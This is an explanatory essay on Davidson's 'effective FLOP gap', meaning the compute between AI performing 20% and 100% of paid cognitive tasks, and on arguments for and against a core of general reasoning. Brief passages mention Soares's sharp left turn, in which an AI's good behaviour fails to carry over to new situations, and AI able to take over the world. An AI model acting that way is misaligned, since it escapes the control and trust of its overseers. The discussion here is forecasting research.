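# General Intelligence Thresholds and the Gap Between Partial and Full Automation

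## How the gap between partial and full automation is defined

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a common name for AI that can do practically all the mental work people do. Current systems do some of that work, and forecasters disagree about how the rest will follow. Some think general reasoning arrives almost at once, so they expect AI that does a small share of human cognitive work to need only a little more training before it can do nearly all of it. Others expect a long stretch in which AI does some tasks well and others badly. Which view is right affects how much warning governments, firms and workers would get. The question is hard to debate in ordinary words because "a little more" and "a long stretch" can refer to ability, computing power or years.

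Much of the vocabulary for quantifying the gap between partial and full automation comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how much more computation it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do a fifth of them. He called this the effective FLOP gap, or "the gap" for short.

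### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train an AI system. The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

Algorithms improve as well, so that a given number of operations yields a more capable system than it did a few years earlier. Effective compute folds this in:

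effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Davidson measures training compute relative to the algorithms of 2020. If a later year's algorithms are ten times as efficient, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that year counts as 10^27. A developer can therefore gain an order of magnitude by spending ten times as much, buying chips that do ten times as much per dollar, or finding training methods that are ten times as efficient, which all count equally in the framework.

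That last assumption is a simplification. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objects that better algorithms do not multiply compute by a fixed number. The reviewer compares the transformer with the LSTM, the neural network design it replaced in language models. An LSTM needs roughly X^1.18 times a certain baseline of compute to match a transformer trained on X times that baseline. Using the transformer is therefore equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much compute at a thousand times the baseline, and about 40 times as much at a billion times. This means the width of the gap depends on which algorithms are used to define the unit of compute. A gap of 4 OOMs in LSTM terms is about 3.4 in transformer terms, and three such improvements in a row would shrink it to about 2.4. Davidson's figures are all in 2020 units, so anyone who compares them with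 later training runs has to convert.

### Which tasks count, and for how much

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes all office work and much manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include making sense of what he sees and hears, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do with his hands.

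Tasks differ in importance, and Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of task T = (all pay people earn while doing T) ÷ (all pay people earn)

Task coverage is the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighted by pay. In an economy of two people who work the same hours, a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends three quarters of her time drafting and the rest advising clients, while a clerk earns $20 an hour for filing. Drafting accounts for $75 of every $120 in wages, so an AI that can only draft covers 62.5% of cognitive tasks, even though drafting takes up 37.5% of the hours.

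The weights have some odd effects. Translation counts for little because machine translation had already made it cheap by 2020, and work invented after 2020 counts for nothing. As Davidson admits, nobody has a good way to measure coverage directly.

He counts a task as one AI can do if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that an organisation would profit from the engineering and workflow changes the AI requires, and could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. A model that could handle insurance claims only after an insurer had spent five years rebuilding its records would not qualify. Coverage therefore depends partly on workplaces, and practical barriers to automating half a job can hold coverage down until AI can do nearly all of the job. Coverage includes tasks that AI could readily perform even if no organisation has installed the AI.

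Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once one system does it well enough, but it can automate the task only when there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does that work. If people write a billion emails a day, AI that writes excellent emails has not automated email until it can write more than a billion a day. Davidson defines the gap by the tasks AI can perform, but forecasts timing by the tasks it can automate. The difference hardly matters in his central scenario, because a world with enough compute to train AGI could run roughly ten trillion copies of it. If training AGI took little compute, a shortage of chips for running it could delay automation for a while.

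### Task coverage as a function of compute

With these pieces, task coverage becomes a function f(C), the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with effective compute C can readily perform. Let C(x) be the smallest amount of effective compute at which coverage reaches x. Then

gap = log10 C(100%) − log10 C(20%)

In Davidson's central scenario coverage reaches 20% at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, so the gap is 36 − 32 = 4 OOMs.

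The roboticist Hans Moravec's "landscape of human competence" illustrates this function. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) placed arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, with computer performance as water slowly flooding the land. The image becomes a definition if the area of each patch represents the pay attached to a task and its height represents how hard the task is for AI, measured in OOMs of effective compute, as Davidson's reviewer proposed. Coverage is then the share of land under water, and the gap is how far the water must rise between covering the first fifth of the land and covering all of it. The gap is narrow if the land is a flat plateau and wide if it has both plains and mountains.

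Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. A fifth of cognitive work was also worth roughly $10 trillion a year when he wrote, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers.

Because the gap runs to 100%, the small share of paid work that is hardest to automate sets its upper end. Suppose coverage climbs from 20% to 95% within one OOM and the last 5% takes four more. The gap is then 5 OOMs, which suggests gradual automation even though most of the change happened within the first OOM. Two curves with the same gap can therefore describe very different paths to full automation, and Davidson draws his by interpolating between the two ends. He also assumes that C(100%) is finite. The research institute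 Epoch AI makes the same assumption in its later GATE model of automation, which treats every task as automatable once enough compute and innovation have accumulated.

f(C) is well defined only if the AI's thinking time is also held fixed. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He guesses that longer thinking could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Comparing a model that answers at once with one that works for an hour therefore mixes the effects of training compute and the compute used to run the model.

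### Davidson's estimate

His best guess for the gap is about 4 orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The table lists the evidence from the full report, with the weight from 1 to 5 that he gave each kind.

| Evidence | Gap it points to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from AI of 2022, judged well short of 20% coverage, to the compute thought sufficient for AGI | at most about 9 OOMs | 5 for the AGI end, 3 for the current-AI end |
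| Spread in the compute language models need for different benchmarks, and AI's uneven strengths generally | more than 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, with about two more such steps needed | about 4 to 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks may need training on problems that last months, not seconds | more than 5 | 2 |
| Chimpanzee and human brains | 1 to 2 (about 3 for animal comparisons overall) | 2 |
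| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3, with 0.5 possible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | smaller, no figure | 4 |

Evidence from AI raises the estimate, while evidence from brains and workplaces lowers it. The estimate also depends on how much compute AGI needs. If 10^30 FLOP would be enough, Davidson's best guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs, because current systems would be closer to AGI. If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP or more, it rises to 5 or 6. The median gap in his simulations is 3.3 OOMs, because he discards combinations of assumptions that imply AI at the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy.

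The reviewer objected to how the evidence was combined. Brain comparisons rank tasks by how much intelligence a person needs for them, but some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. The reviewer argued that this can only widen the gap, so the brain figures are lower bounds, and the highest should be used instead of an average. This seems right as far as it goes, and Davidson concedes that most of his evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale. Applied strictly, the reviewer's rule would put the gap above 4 OOMs. However, the argument from practical barriers supports a smaller gap, and it is not a lower bound. Since every row rests on guesses about systems from 2022 or earlier, the range of 1 to 8 OOMs deserves more trust than the central estimate of 4.

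### Threshold, narrow gap, fast takeoff

People who argue about sudden automation often conflate three claims. The first is that AI's coverage of tasks begins to climb steeply once some underlying ability, such as reasoning, passes a threshold. The second is that the gap in compute between partial and full automation is narrow. The third is that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, is short in calendar time.

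They are connected by a chain. Coverage depends on ability, ability on effective compute, and effective compute on the date. If ability has a score, then

gap = points of ability between 20% and 100% coverage × OOMs per point

years of takeoff ≈ gap ÷ OOMs gained per year

Invented numbers on a 100-point scale show that each claim can be true while the other two are false.

| What holds | Points from 20% to 100% coverage | OOMs per point | Gap | OOMs per year | Years |
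|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a threshold | 2 | 4 | 8 OOMs | 0.5 | 16 |
| Only a narrow gap | 50 | 0.02 | 1 OOM | 0.1 | 10 |
| Only a fast takeoff | 50 | 0.12 | 6 OOMs | 6 | 1 |

In the top row, only two points of reasoning separate a modest assistant from AGI, but gaining them requires a hundred million times as much compute. In the middle row, coverage rises evenly over half the scale, and a tenfold increase in compute covers that distance. Takeoff is still slow because compute has almost stopped growing, perhaps because governments or developers have decided to slow down. The bottom row has no threshold and a wide gap, but researchers cross the gap in a year by discovering a training method worth six orders of magnitude of compute.

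In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson assigns a probability of about 6% to a jump near the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He mainly argues that takeoff can be fast without a jump, because continuous progress can be steep enough to cross a gap of several orders of magnitude in a few years.

The threshold claim has a weakness that the other two lack, because ability has no units, unlike compute and years. Stretching the ability scale around the critical level makes a sharp rise in coverage look gradual, and compressing it does the opposite. So a claim about a threshold is informative only if the scale means something independently of coverage, as an IQ score or a rate of errors per step does. Similarly, a startling improvement from one model to the next tells you very little about the gap until you know how many orders of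 magnitude of effective compute separate the two models.

### The two camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the best-known proponent of a narrow gap. Davidson attributes Yudkowsky's expectations partly to his interpretation of the step from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky's position is hard to plot as f(C), since the decisive change might be a new insight rather than a larger training run, but the narrow-gap view corresponds to a curve that stays low over many orders of magnitude and then rises from 20% to 100% within one or two. If there is a core of general reasoning, a single ability that lets a system learn almost any cognitive task, the curve is close to a vertical step, and the period when AI can do only half of human work is short or never occurs.

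Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is a well-known defender of the gradualist view. He argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be continuous. Gradualists expect f(C) to start rising early and keep rising over a wide range of compute, because AI's comparative advantages let it do some tasks long before others. The curve may well flatten near the top, where the hardest tasks are. Davidson's central estimate falls between the camps.

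The two curves can look the same at 20% coverage. If the gap between 20% and 100% coverage is one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, the next tenfold increase in effective compute raises coverage to 100%. If the gap is 5 OOMs and coverage climbs evenly, the same increase raises it to 36%.

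## The argument that general reasoning comes as one piece

The simplest reason to expect a gap of one OOM instead of five is that most cognitive work might depend on the same thing. Drafting a contract, debugging a program and planning a warehouse all involve working out what to do in a situation that nobody has fully described in advance. If one ability underlies all three, AI without it will do all three badly, and AI that acquires it will soon do all three well. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

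1. A single ability or algorithm, the core of general reasoning, underlies most cognitive work.
2. AI without the core can readily perform only a small share of cognitive tasks.
3. A small further step, in compute or in algorithms, produces AI with the core.
4. AI with the core can soon readily perform nearly all the remaining tasks.

If all four hold, task coverage rises from 20% to 100% within a narrow range of effective compute.

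The premises affect the width of the gap in different ways. Let C(core) be the smallest amount of effective compute at which AI has the core. If AI without the core never reaches 20% coverage, C(20%) is at least as large as C(core), so

gap ≤ log10 C(100%) − log10 C(core)

In that case the width of the gap depends only on how much more compute it takes to get from the core to full coverage. If the core is a small step from today's systems, there would be little warning, but the gap would be no narrower. If AI without the core does get past 20%, the gap also includes the compute between that point and the core. For example, if specialised systems reach 20% coverage at 10^29 FLOP, the core appears at 10^32 and full coverage follows at 10^33, the gap is 4 OOMs, only one of which comes after the core appears.

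The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler deny that such a core exists and picture advanced AI as a large collection of specialised abilities. People who believe in a core disagree about what it is.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, or the ability to bring about preferred outcomes with few resources in many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. This definition is close to the idea of a core. His case for a sudden rise, however, rests on self-improvement. He compares an AI that improves its own algorithms to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that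 each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Yudkowsky similarly expects an AI's self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate, with perhaps only a narrow range in between.

Self-improvement of this kind would shorten takeoff without narrowing the gap. Yudkowsky's paper is compatible with a wide gap, because he thinks an AI could start the process while very good at computer science but still poor at, for example, manipulating people. He also doubted that generality is all-or-nothing. He allowed that humans might be 1% of the way past some threshold of what minds can think about, and he preferred to call human intelligence more general than a chimpanzee's rather than simply general.

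Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) moved the emphasis from self-improvement to generality. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some team's AI to begin working well far outside the situations it trained on. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this a sharp left turn, and a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes his post as an elaboration of a point in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. Soares mainly worries that an AI's good behaviour will not carry over to new situations along with its abilities, but the mechanism he proposes also matters for task coverage. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as counting apples and counting pebbles both teach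 arithmetic. An AI that has learned enough of these lessons can apply them to problems it has never seen.

This is a good reason to believe in some kind of core. But Soares gives no figure for how much training separates the first of these lessons from mastery, and he treats the process as a matter of degree. He says humans far outperform chimpanzees but still reason quite imperfectly.

Writers in this tradition disagree about whether today's language models are on the way to the core. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes says they are not. He expects that language models will never run large projects unaided, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue, whatever developers add to them. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thought in 2023 that transformers, the networks inside language models, were unlikely to be capable of general intelligence.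 Soares's 2022 post does not specify an architecture, and he and Yudkowsky leave the question open in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which predates modern language models, lists a research breakthrough as one possible route and an unprecedented amount of computing power as another.

Whether language models have a weak form of the core determines what counts as evidence. If they do, their improvement over many orders of magnitude directly measures how quickly the core matures. If they don't, that record covers only AI without the core, and coverage could still jump when someone finds the missing piece. People who hold this second view can keep believing in a narrow gap almost regardless of what language models do. Soares acknowledges a similar problem with his own view. He expects people who doubt it now to keep doubting it until it is too late,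 because most of the advance evidence is already available.

### A simple learning algorithm

Byrnes argues that the core of general reasoning is a learning algorithm, and that the human cortex proves one exists. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of characteristic cell types and connections. Byrnes concludes that it runs more or less one algorithm throughout, which starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning from experience. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, and dozens of theories about what each layer does contradict one another. Byrnes adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome and that evolution changed it little after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

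He expects that once someone finds the algorithm, human-level AI will need about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Based on Davidson's figure for the largest training run that year, this is roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A gaming graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second could do that in about a year.

The uniformity of the cortex is good evidence that one algorithm can learn many kinds of skill, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is enough for general reasoning. Mice also have a six-layered cortex with the same basic plan, yet they cannot learn skills such as drafting contracts. If the cortex contains the core of general reasoning, then mice have it too, and the difference between mice and people comes from size, wiring, experience or something outside the cortex. Uniform circuitry also does not by itself indicate general reasoning. The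 cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is more uniform than the cortex and holds most of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it can still reason.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises the brain's many kinds of cell and suggests that this variety could show researchers how to improve AI. The cortex could still have a common plan, but the variety makes it less likely that a short description of that plan captures everything that matters. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. If so, developers would reach AGI by adding parts to a language model, and coverage might rise a little with each part.

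Even a very simple core need not bring a sudden rise in coverage. Transformers and their training procedure are simple enough to describe in a few pages. They also fit the idea of a general learning algorithm quite well, since they can learn translation, programming or chess from the same random starting point. Yet developers needed many orders of magnitude more compute to get from the first transformers to useful assistants. Byrnes would reply that transformers are the wrong algorithm. That may be true, but his case then rests on the particular properties of an algorithm nobody has seen, rather than on its simplicity.

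Byrnes also has to explain why such a valuable algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of well-funded searching. He points to simple ideas that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproven when he wrote despite a $1 million prize. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, is more sceptical. The group looked for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress in a technology, and had verified around five. Since people have invented many simple things, simplicity alone cannot make such jumps likely. Byrnes's examples show that people overlook simple ideas for a long time. But only the nuclear chain reaction, which he offers tentatively, resembles the kind of jump a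 narrow gap requires, in which one idea takes a technology from almost useless to overwhelming.

### Universality and Turing completeness

Ruthenis made the most explicit case that generality is all or nothing. He argued that a generally intelligent system can efficiently work out new methods for any kind of problem, however unfamiliar, and that one that falls slightly short of this is a different kind of system.

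His model is Turing completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. This property has no useful degrees. A programming language with no way to repeat a step cannot express most programs, but adding one kind of loop can let it express all of them. If minds work the same way, an AI that is missing one ingredient might do very little, and adding that ingredient would give it all the missing abilities at once.

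Ruthenis argues that humans are past the threshold because people seem able to understand whatever they study. A zoologist can work out why an octopus behaves as it does, but the octopus cannot understand the zoologist. If human minds were not fully general, he would expect to find animals whose successful behaviour made no sense to anyone, and natural processes that nobody could model. This is fairly weak evidence, because a limit on human understanding might be hard to notice. People may dismiss a pattern they cannot grasp as noise, or never ask the question that would expose the limit.

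The analogy has a more basic problem: very simple systems are Turing-complete. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of cells that are each on or off. A table with eight entries determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given enough time, this system can run any program. A critic pointed out in the 2023 discussion of Ruthenis's argument that if generality in minds is as easy to achieve, the recurrent neural networks of 1995 may already have had it. In that case, the decades of gradual progress since then would have taken place in systems that already had the core.

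Ruthenis replied that a mind needs more than a Turing-complete component. It also needs a universal system for manipulating its own concepts, and he thinks such a system forms only once there is a critical mass of concepts and rules of thumb for it to work on. Otherwise, he said, the hand-written symbolic AI of the last century would have succeeded. This answers the objection, but because an AI builds up that critical mass gradually, the analogy no longer shows that the step to generality is small.

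Turing completeness also implies nothing about speed or skill. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2013, using the example of a person who cannot understand linear algebra. With an endless paper tape and an endless life, that person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, one step at a time, and still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky added that an immortal mouse would be past the same threshold. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common rough estimate, a person who completes one operation a second would need about 30 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought.

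Task coverage depends on efficiency, which universality leaves out. A system that could do any job, but only in a million years, would be of no use to an employer, so its coverage would be zero. Another critic of Ruthenis said that one could probably build an AGI in his sense out of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of 2022, by letting it reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, but that the result would be uneconomical. Universality may well be all or nothing, but Ruthenis's own definition also requires a system to find new methods "efficiently", and efficiency comes in degrees.

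A similar ambiguity surfaced in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised, and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but maintained that brains are extremely general because their architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

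LeCun is right about universal intelligence, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n possible inputs of n bits, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules that answer yes or no to each input. Systems that can be fully described in b bits can implement at most 2^b of these rules. Since 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion, systems described in a trillion bits can implement only a vanishingly small fraction of the rules for 40-bit inputs. No brain or computer comes close to being universal in this sense.

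But full task coverage doesn't require an ability to solve every possible problem. It requires only the tasks people do for pay, all of which human brains can manage. A single core could underlie all of those tasks even if it were useless for nearly all the problems that are mathematically possible, so LeCun's point doesn't refute the argument for a narrow gap. But Hassabis's version of generality doesn't support a narrow gap, because it assumes the learner has as much time, memory and data as it needs.

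### A hidden quantity that crosses a threshold

The argument does not require a switch inside AI systems. Some internal quantity might grow smoothly with compute, and coverage might rise sharply once that quantity passes a certain level. One of Ruthenis's critics held a similar view. He agreed that universality is all or nothing, but expected AI to acquire it once properties such as the complexity and generality of its learned methods had grown far enough. He did not expect ability to jump at that point, and thought language models might already have passed it.

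Another participant in the discussion suggested a mathematical model, the geometric series. Suppose each lesson that people teach an AI lets it work out r further lessons by itself, each of which leads to another r, and so on. The total number of lessons it learns for each one taught is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the AI learns two lessons for each one taught. At 0.8 it learns five, at 0.9 ten and at 0.99 a hundred, and at 1 there is no limit. A steady rise in r therefore produces modest gains for a long time and then rapidly growing ones. This fits Ruthenis's description, in which an AI below the threshold needs outside correction whenever it enters unfamiliar territory, while an AI above it can keep building new ideas on its own earlier ones.

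Suppose developers in this model teach an AI 2% of cognitive tasks directly, and it extends this to 2% ÷ (1 − r) of them, up to a maximum of 100%. Coverage reaches 20% when r is 0.9 and 100% when r is 0.98. The gap between those two points, measured in effective compute, depends on how fast r approaches 1. If every tenfold increase in effective compute halves the shortfall, 1 − r, the shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.02 in about 2.3 OOMs. If every tenfold increase cuts the shortfall by only a fifth, the same drop takes about 7.2 OOMs. These results don't depend on the choice of 2%, because going from 20% to 100% coverage requires the shortfall to shrink fivefold whatever share developers teach directly.

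So even if coverage rises explosively with a hidden quantity, most of Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs remains possible. Where the gap falls in that range depends on how steeply the hidden quantity rises with compute, and nobody has measured that for a quantity of this kind.

How fast a system grows after it crosses the threshold is a separate question. Fermi's pile had a k of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, Yudkowsky notes, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. But an AI that can build on its own ideas may also depend on slow steps, such as running experiments, collecting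 data or waiting for a customer to respond, and those would set its pace.

The critic who expected no jump also asked why this feedback loop would be more powerful than existing ones, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI. Ruthenis answered that existing data may contain enough information to settle many open questions in science, so a good enough reasoner could make discoveries without waiting for new experiments. He cited AI systems that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had devised by hand. That is a reasonable example for science, but much paid work depends on facts that no existing data contains, such as which of a company's suppliers is about to miss a deadline.

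### What evolution's quick step can show

Whatever form the core takes, the main evidence that only a small step leads to it comes from human evolution. One lineage of apes went from using simple tools to landing on the Moon in a short time by evolutionary standards. Soares points out that humans broke sharply from earlier trends on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo an animal can carry. Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. One might expect such a slowdown if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he attributes most of the difference between the species to better algorithms.

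Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made brain circuits more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy while keeping the same abilities. Instead it grew, so improvements in its algorithms must on balance have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns to intelligence over that period, but it does very little to show how large the returns were, as he acknowledges.

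Paul Christiano, who resumed his dispute with Yudkowsky in 2021, replies that for most of their history, chimpanzees and their ancestors were selected mainly for finding food, avoiding predators and getting along with other chimpanzees. There was little selection for making technology, doing science or passing on culture, so it is not surprising that a few simple changes could make an ape far better at science. The sudden appearance of human abilities may reflect when selection began to favor them rather than how hard they were to produce.

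AI Impacts makes the same point and argues that if evolution had been selecting for humanlike success all along, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse. The record would then have shown a series of intermediate creatures. AI developers do aim at the work people pay for, and they have strong commercial reasons to make any cheap improvement as soon as they can. We would expect that kind of search to produce partly capable systems.

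Christiano's reply explains the timing more naturally, but it leaves part of the evolutionary argument intact. As Soares says, nobody bred humans for rocket engineering, yet they turned out to be able to do it. Abilities that evolution never selected for arrived together with the ones it selected. This supports the idea that many kinds of cognitive work share a common basis, whether or not the step to that basis was small.

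Some of the human advantage may also come from groups rather than individual minds. Language let discoveries accumulate over generations, and no single person could build an aircraft from nothing. Yudkowsky himself found the argument for a one-time threshold in communication much stronger than the argument for a threshold in generality. If communication explains most of the human advantage, AI is unlikely to repeat the jump in the same way, because language models already start with much of what people have written.

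### From a weak core to a competent one

Suppose that a core exists and some AI system has just acquired it. The gap is narrow only if little effective compute separates this first, weak version from one that can do practically all paid cognitive work.

A weak core might be able to learn any job eventually, but too slowly to be worth employing. For example, a person might need 1,000 hours of practice to learn an occupation, while an AI needs a million. If every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the practice the AI needs by a factor of ten, it catches up with people after 3 OOMs. If every tenfold increase only halves the practice, catching up takes about 10 OOMs. The AI has the core throughout in both cases. Some occupations also tolerate slow learners better than others, particularly where practice is easy to simulate, so coverage could rise gradually all the way to full automation.

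Ruthenis accepts that a weak AGI is possible. A critic asked why the jump, if there is one, wouldn't end at or below the human level. Ruthenis saw no reason for progress to stop there, and argued that developers would likely train straight past a weak AGI because it looks, from the outside, much like a very capable system without the core. His argument includes no estimate of how many OOMs they would pass through on the way.

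Byrnes comes closest to giving a number, since he expects human-level AI to need only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP with the right algorithm. The gap could still be wide, because 20% coverage might need only a thousandth of that. But a developer with enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run has some 30,000 times what Byrnes thinks necessary, and could cross a gap of 3 or 4 OOMs in one run without buying new chips.

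A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* draws the opposite conclusion from the same abundance of compute. The first version of a new algorithm is usually inefficient, but large clusters can make it work anyway. Someone would therefore probably use a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. On this view, even a completely new kind of AI takes a while to pass through the human range, and it can do some useful work before it can do the rest. The outcome depends on whether the first working version is 30,000 times less efficient than the final one or already close to it. Either could be true if a core exists.

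## The case that AI takes over work gradually

Even if general reasoning consists of many separate abilities, the gap between partial and full automation could still be narrow, because those abilities might all become feasible within the same order of magnitude of compute. Gradualists therefore need a reason to expect the abilities to arrive far apart. Hanson, Christiano and Drexler each offer a different one.

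### Many small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute the two had on blogs in late 2008. Hanson sees ability as mostly a large stock of separate knowledge and tools, which people build up piece by piece. His main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that his team build software to help it build better software. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if self-improving tools could ever carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, they should have done so then. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

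Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project. Most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He calls a design "lumpy" when its quality depends on a few crucial choices. If capable AI needs four equally important insights, each provides a quarter of the progress, compared with 0.01% if it needs 10,000. AI would be very lumpy if it had a core of general reasoning.

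Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a system can use its output to improve itself, and that this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. By 2021 he had a stronger reply, because GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had turned out far broader than Hanson's picture implied. It had learned a huge number of details from text through one training procedure, without anyone supplying them one at a time. Ability may well consist of thousands of details, as Hanson says, but that no longer implies that AI acquires them slowly.

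Engelbart's story is also about whether one team can outrun the rest, but the gap could be narrow even if every developer crossed it at the same time. Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be uploaded human brains, which would start with everything a person knows, so his argument for slow accumulation applies only to software that people write or train.

### Slightly worse versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases its argument more on competition than on what ability consists of. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so when many people are trying, someone makes the worse version first. If that version is nearly as useful, people are already using it when the better one arrives. Financial incentives also favor gradual progress. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost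 certainly have profited by raising half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy.

Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so Christiano expects annual growth to rise from roughly 3% to about 19% before it reaches 100%. Alexander reports that Christiano, despite his reputation as a gradualist, gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

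Past growth loosely supports Christiano's prediction, which fails only if one doubling of world output takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* finds that no doubling since the year 1100 took less than a third as long as the one before. But Davidson thinks there is more than a 20% chance that AI will bring a doubling over eight times as fast as the previous one.

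Christiano's argument doesn't determine the width of the gap, because it doesn't specify how much worse "slightly worse" is. Halving a training budget removes 0.3 OOMs of compute. If each halving lowers task coverage by 20 percentage points, coverage drops from 100% to 20% in four halvings, and the gap is 1.2 OOMs. If each halving lowers it by only 4 points, the same drop takes 20 halvings, and the gap is 6 OOMs. In both cases, a slightly worse version always comes first. The argument is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in coverage, but much weaker evidence that coverage rises gradually with compute.

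### Many specialised services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that AI could cover all human work without a general agent. In his picture, developers keep adding specialised services, which might translate contracts, design circuits or help build new services. Eventually the collection covers everything people do, though no single service could replace a person.

Davidson's definition of AGI allows for this, since it includes collections of systems. But he expects a single system better than people at nearly everything to follow very soon after the collection is complete.

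Drexler's route can be gradual even if the gap in compute is narrow. Suppose full coverage requires 1,000 equally valuable services, and each needs a training run of 10^28 FLOP. Developers who add 50 a year need 16 years to get from 20% coverage to 100%. The largest training run never grows, and the total compute spent on training rises only fivefold, or 0.7 OOMs. People spend the 16 years gathering data and building products, and services that help build other services could shorten that time a lot. The gap in compute is wide only if some kinds of work need far larger training runs than others.

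### Why some work needs more compute

AI has a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that it is much better at them than at others, relative to people. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several causes of this unevenness.

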